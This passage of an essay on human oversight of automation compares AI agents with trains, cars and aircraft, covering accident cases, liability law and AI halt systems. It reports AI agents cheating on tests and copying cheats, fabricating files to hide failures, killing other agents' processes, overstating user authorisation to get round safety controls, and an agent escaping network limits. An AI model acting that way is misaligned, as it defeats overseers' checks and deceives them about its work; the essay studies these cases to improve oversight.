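Even in teams whose record was still empty, where agents had no example of cheating to copy, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

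Vaid thinks agents treat the "accepted" label as permission to cheat. Agents can also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that legitimate code can't, which may be why many copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. A supervisor who catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it has only partly dealt with the problem. Deleting it might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This does not show that one company's models are generally safer, because Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 94% figure comes from tasks with no honest way to pass, and agents have less reason to copy a cheat when honest code can pass.

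If one agent in a team of 16 has cheated, a supervisor who inspects one submission at random has a 6% chance of finding the cheating. Once 15 have cheated, the chance is 94%, but by then nearly all the work is bad. Inspecting the first pieces of work closely, before other agents build on them, is better than sampling the same number at the end.

Warnings also worked best before the record showed a cheat as accepted. When the record had no labels, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 of 80 cheated if an honest agent had posted a warning. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

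### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must do their own work while checking an agent that produces plans, actions and explanations faster than they can read them. They cope by skimming the output and trusting the agent, and, like Bainbridge's operators, they lose practice in the skills that checking requires.

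Their argument goes beyond Bainbridge's because developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the next version will produce more output like that, and its users will check even less. Unlike a train's automation, an agent trained this way could get worse because the people supervising it stopped paying attention.

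The evidence for these steps varies in kind and strength.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People review by shortcut | Interviews with developers and users' own accounts | Studies of automation bias with older decision aids |
| Attention and skill decline | Mostly users' own accounts | Process control, other automation, and people who write essays with chatbots |
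| Training on approvals makes agents harder to oversee | No direct test | People's preference for chatbots that agree with them |
| Agents hide failures that people are unlikely to find | A study in which agents covered up failures, for example by fabricating files | None needed, since older machines did not write reports |

The training loop is a hypothesis. The first step has good support, including the experiments in which people missed agents' silent defects. The second is plausible, but interviews can't show whether the same person catches fewer errors after a year of supervising agents. Any such effect would have plenty of time to develop, since Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later study by Anthropic. Users interrupt more as they gain experience, which suggests that they don't simply become passive, though it doesn't show that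 they interrupt at the right moments.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and the user has to keep up with a plan in progress. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because a tired reader may not study an explanation and may trust the agent more just because it gave one.

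Some of their proposals would make people think before they see the agent's answer. A reviewer could first write down their own decision, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" Other proposals would have organisations schedule regular work without AI, share shifts on long tasks, and use reviewers who do not benefit when the agent's work passes. Employers could also watch for reviewers who get faster while their approval rate stays the same.

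Mitchell and colleagues recognise that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to game it. A reviewer under pressure to spend longer on each task can leave the window open. Catching planted errors is harder to fake. An experiment like the one Gan and Gan propose for automated checkers could use planted errors to provide the missing evidence about people who supervise agents.

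### How far the transport findings apply

A train driver knows what a correct journey looks like, but someone who gives an agent an open-ended task may not know what they want until they see the result. Anthropic had teams of agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game for people to play. Every version was bad, with confusing controls and a pace that did not suit human players. Assigning roles to the agents or putting one in charge made little difference. Research on missed signals depends on everyone agreeing what a fault is, so it applies when an agent deletes the wrong file but is of little use when agents make a dull game.

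**Stopping safely.** A level 3 car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane, but agents have no agreed equivalent. In another Anthropic test, three agents were told to rewrite the same program in three different languages, and none knew about the others. Some wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the other agents' programs. Pausing an agent does not stop a script it has already started. For a coding agent, a safe stop might mean ending every process it has launched and keeping its changes out of the live system. An agent that trades shares or answers patients' questions would need a different definition, which the designer would have to work out before the agent starts.

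Drivers in takeover studies took almost three seconds on average to respond. In that time, an agent in the queue experiment could send more than 80 requests. People can't react fast enough to prevent errors at that speed, so software has to respond first, as automatic train protection does when it brakes a speeding train. The person's job begins after the agent has stopped, when they usually have more time than a driver or pilot would.

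An agent's summary comes from the same system that did the work, so it doesn't give supervisors an independent check like the one pilots get by comparing a suspect altimeter with the others on board. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Anthropic's monitoring still caught cases in which the model got around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, which could still mean dozens in a million. Supervisors therefore need logs and test results that the agent cannot edit.

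Practice won't help a supervisor whose agent is better at the work than they have ever been, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. The 747 pilots could have regained their forgotten skills through practice, but few people could ever have written the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean solves this problem for mathematics, because a program that checks a proof can be much simpler than the proof's author. No such program exists for a legal strategy or a medical research plan, so the supervisor may have to rely on outside experts or on how well earlier work turned out.

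In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory and identified four requirements for overseeing agents: a person must know what the system can do, see its actions, have control over it, and intervene in time. A pilot must also meet all four, but the aircraft's design and compulsory training provide much of what is needed. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility instead of leaving it to each user.

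In other ways, agents are easier to supervise than vehicles. A person who doubts a change to a program can usually pause the work, read the log, restore an earlier version and run the task again. The vigilance decrement therefore matters less for someone supervising an agent than for a driver.

Testing is also much easier. A railway could not stage 120 collisions to compare two signalling systems, but Anthropic ran the conflict over programming languages 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. A company can rehearse its own agents' failures in the same way, including several at once, to find out how many its staff can handle.

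Some of an agent's work can't be undone. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a customer's data after sending it to a stranger. A person also has to find an error before other work depends on it. In a team of agents that read one another's code, the person may have only minutes to do so.

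## Who may overrule whom, and who answers for the result

A supervisor who spots an error in time still needs the power to act on it. People in charge of automation may be able to stop the machine, overrule it with an action of their own, release an action it is holding back, or change the limits within which it works. Different people often hold these powers. A metro passenger who pulls the emergency handle, for example, can stop a train but has no say in when it leaves again.

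### How trains, cars, aircraft and agents divide the powers

At GoA0 and at SAE levels 0 and 1, the driver has nearly all the power over how the vehicle moves. The table shows who holds each power elsewhere.

| | Stop | Overrule | Release a held action | Change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train at GoA1 | Driver or ATP | ATP overrules a driver who goes too fast | Signalling staff or system, by extending the movement authority | Railway, under its safety regulator |
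| Train at GoA2 | Driver or ATP | Driver overrules ATO, and ATP overrules both | As at GoA1, but the driver also starts each automatic run | As at GoA1 |
| Train at GoA3 or GoA4 | System, control centre or any staff on board | Remote operator takes over from ATO | An authorised and competent person, after an obstacle stop at GoA4 | As at GoA1 |
| Car at level 2 | Driver, or the car if the driver ignores its warnings | Driver overrules the car | Driver, unless the car has locked the function | Carmaker, within the approval rules |
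| Car at level 3 | Driver, or the car if nobody responds | Driver overrules the car | Driver | As at level 2 |
| Robotaxi at level 4 | The car, or the company by suspending service | Remote staff advise, but the car may reject the advice | Remote assistant, when the car asks for confirmation | Company, within its permits |
| Airliner | Nobody, once it is in the air | Pilots disconnect the autopilot | Controller, by giving a clearance | Manufacturer, under its safety regulator |
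| AI agent | User, a monitoring system or the company running it | User redirects the agent | Approver | User, employer and developer, each for different settings |

ATP can brake against the driver's wishes, but it can't make the train go faster than the driver wants. Railways can let both the driver and ATP stop the train because a stationary train is usually safe. They are stricter about who may release a stopped train. The Washington operators were able to move their trains in stop-and-proceed mode, but they needed permission to use it and didn't have it.

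Aircraft designers can't settle a disagreement between pilot and machine by stopping the aircraft. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a button, but on a modern Airbus, the pilot's commands still pass through other computers before they reach the control surfaces. In normal operation, these computers won't let the aircraft bank more steeply than 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed them. Airbus's design protects better against a panicking pilot, while Boeing's is safer when the limit itself is wrong. When Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings, it also lost the automatic protection that would have prevented the co-pilot from stalling it.

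The people who change a machine's limits are usually far away from it. When RDW approved a lower limit on how far Tesla's system may exceed the speed limit, drivers had no part in the decision, although they remain responsible for the car's speed.

### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and gives its crew an order, called a resolution advisory. The two systems coordinate their orders so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

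A controller in Zurich noticed late that a Tupolev and a 757 were on converging courses, and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the cockpit timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). In it, one of the Tupolev's crew points out that the TCAS instruction is to climb, and another answers that the controller is guiding them down. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the first TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on board.

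The Tupolev's crew did not tell the controller that TCAS had ordered a climb, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The 757's crew reported their descent, but too late to help. The controller was therefore giving orders without knowing that they contradicted TCAS.

The crew had no clear rule on whether to obey TCAS or the controller. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012), American regulations put TCAS first, but those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, did not cover conflicts between the two. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions and treated TCAS as an additional aid. A near miss in Japan had already shown the danger in January 2001, when a trainee controller gave one of two airliners an instruction that contradicted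 TCAS. By Albright's account, the aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, missed each other by 35 feet because the pilots saw each other.

ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, allows exceptions only for basic safety needs, such as avoiding the ground.

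FlightGlobal reports that the investigators had argued that TCAS can work only if crews follow its orders without reservation. If one crew disobeys, even with good intentions, the other crew's correct manoeuvre can put the two aircraft on a collision course. Under this rule, pilots must sometimes obey an unnecessary order. But two crews and a controller can't work out in 36 seconds which of them has the best information, so someone has to decide that in advance.

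### The 737 MAX crews

A clear rule about who may overrule the machine doesn't help people who don't know what the machine is doing. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The software acted on readings from a single sensor, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS software soon after Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta. The captain used the switches on his control column to raise the nose more than 20 times, and each time the software pushed it down again. He could have stopped it by using two switches between the seats to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. Flight 610's crew did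 not find this solution, and all 189 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise such a fault as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a checklist, and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the other alarms a failed sensor would set off. Lion Air's crew faced a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings at the same time. The stabiliser also moved in bursts rather than continuously, which made it harder to recognise that the checklist applied.

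After the first accident, Boeing and the American regulator told airlines to use the cut-off switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the stabiliser back by hand against the force of the air. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

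Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once in each event. It also limited the software's effect so that pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column, without first diagnosing the fault.

### Blaming the nearest human

Formal authority also affects who takes the blame afterwards, because it is easy to ask why a person with an off switch did not use it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines high-profile accidents and their press coverage, and argues that responsibility tends to fall on a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, describes Elish's idea as the operator absorbing the blame and protecting the technology's reputation.

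The argument claims that the operator could do little and that the operator took most of the blame, and either claim can be true without the other. Both were true for a while at Überlingen. The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his main telephone line and part of his collision-warning equipment. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision murdered him. But the people who had allowed the arrangement were eventually blamed too. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

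On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier path each time the label changed. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

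The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that a television programme was streaming on her phone, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

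Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. The company expressed regret and pointed to improvements in its safety programme. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

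Elish's second claim fits this outcome well, since Vasquez was the only person convicted. Her first claim fits less well. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was some 110 metres from Herzberg when it detected her, and a car braking hard from that speed can stop in about 30 metres. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid her, as the NTSB also found. Vasquez was at fault for looking away, but Uber was also at fault for building a system that relied on one person's attention to prevent a death. It had given her a monotonous watch, removed the colleague who might have noticed Vasquez looking down, and set the software not to alert her until it was too late.

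*Benavides v. Tesla* was a civil case, so the jury could divide blame in a way that a criminal court can't. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

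McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had not monitored them well enough. In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts awarded against the company:

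| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

The compensation covers only Tesla's one-third share of a loss of about $129 million. The punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of the total, are meant to punish Tesla's own conduct and do not depend on its share of the fault.

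In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, which supports Tesla, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to fit features that are not industry standard. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

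Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the $200 million in punitive damages would fall to about $128 million.

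McGee had more control over his car than the Lion Air captain had over his aircraft, and the jury gave him most of the blame, but it still held the company partly responsible. Benavides therefore counts against the claim that blaming the nearest human always protects the company, though the verdict took six years and a trial. If it survives, carmakers will have a financial reason to take foreseeable inattention into account.

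### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain has tried to settle in advance who answers for a self-driving car's behaviour. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is its user-in-charge. Prosecutors can't charge that person with offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or dangerous driving. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour and may have to pay a penalty. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured while the car drives itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

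The user still has to insure the car, keep it roadworthy and make sure that children wear seat belts. The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out. The Act is therefore fair only if that time is long enough for a driver who has legitimately been doing something else, which makes the takeover studies directly relevant to judging it.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both had a duty to watch the road. Drivers of Level 2 cars in Britain remain responsible for everything the car does, but the Act makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could lead people to think it drives itself. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

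### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 requires the builders of high-risk AI systems to design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the job. This legal duty falls on the employer rather than the overseer, and an employer that fails to meet it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

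These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The earlier date covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These include recruitment, credit scoring and parts of policing.

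An ordinary coding agent is on neither list, so Articles 14 and 26 don't protect a developer who approves its commands. The articles mostly don't apply to cars, aircraft and trains either, because the EU regulates those under separate safety laws.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks duties of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Requiring it anyway can legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer every criticism by saying a human makes the final decision. It can also shift blame from the agency and the vendor to a front-line employee.

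Before adopting a system, institutions would have to show under Green's proposal that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and give evidence that the planned oversight works. They would then submit both to public review. His demand for evidence is hard to dispute after Anthropic's planted-command test, in which professional testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Public review is slower and could also become a formality, and it suits a benefits agency better than a company that changes its agents every month. Article 14's attention to design addresses part of his criticism. But the Act does not require employers to measure how many errors their overseers catch, and without that number nobody can tell whether the overseers are effective.

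### Halting models at OpenAI and Microsoft

AI companies have been building their own ways to halt models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in autumn 2026, that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Staff or a monitoring model can trigger a halt. The software that runs the model then checks the job's permission and rejects its next request for output. The delay comes from stored permissions that take time to expire, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request, much as a train's air brakes come on when the brake pipe loses pressure. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs but not its public services, which have separate shutdown arrangements.

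The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automatic system has decided to stop. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got past its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If someone had ordered a 35-second halt when the alert was acknowledged, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes, most of them before anyone knew, instead of more than two and a half hours.

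OpenAI gives the power to resume work to a different person, the user. In July 2026, it described a monitor it had built for long-running agents, which can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, and users approve nearly all ordinary permission prompts. Britain's rail regulator asks for more before a driverless train moves on after stopping for an obstacle, including a record of the suspected cause. Having to keep a similar record would at least make an agent's user look for the cause of the alarm.

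Senior management decides whether to change the limits. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards for the most capable models, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Washington's Metro, by contrast, needed an outside regulator's permission to extend automatic driving, and the regulator once refused.

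Microsoft has concentrated on how the model itself should behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide models from 2027. It is therefore not evidence of how any current model behaves.

A company needs both an outside halt and a model that accepts shutdown. An outside halt works even if the model resists, just as automatic train protection (ATP) brakes a train whose driver has fallen asleep, but it doesn't stop scripts already running on other computers. A model that accepts shutdown could help to find and end those scripts, if its developers can train it to do so reliably.

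### What makes the power to stop usable

People can't use a stop button well unless they know what the machine is doing. The Lion Air captain could feel the nose dropping but did not know that software was responsible. Someone stopping an AI agent needs a list of everything it has started and a log that the agent can't edit.

How much time there is to respond depends partly on design. Uber's one-second delay spared passengers some needless braking but used up most of the time its software had left to respond. If people still have too little time, either software has to stop first or a rule like the one for TCAS has to set in advance whose order to follow.

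Competent supervisors know how to stop a system without making things worse. The Ethiopian crew's experience shows that this may take more than flipping the right switch. Employers can test this skill by having supervisors stop a live system in a drill, then checking what is still running.

The hardest condition to meet is that stopping should carry no penalty. In the earlier signal-detection example, the supervisor who treated a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm caught 58% of faults, with a d′ of 2. Suppose reprimands make each needless stop five times as costly to that supervisor. β then rises from 4.99 to 24.95, and the best criterion, previously 0.80, becomes:

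c = ln 24.95 / 2 ≈ 1.61

The supervisor then catches Φ(1 − 1.61), or about 27%, of faults. Needless stops fall from about 36 a day to between four and five, so managers who count only delays will think the reprimands have worked.

An employer can't ignore needless stops, since they cost money and may be a sign of poor training. But it can study them without punishing people who stopped the system in good faith, and count the cost of the delay against the organisation, not the individual. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't specify how an employer must treat an overseer who wrongly stops a system. An employer that wants overseers to use their power to stop it has to agree this with them before the first false alarm.
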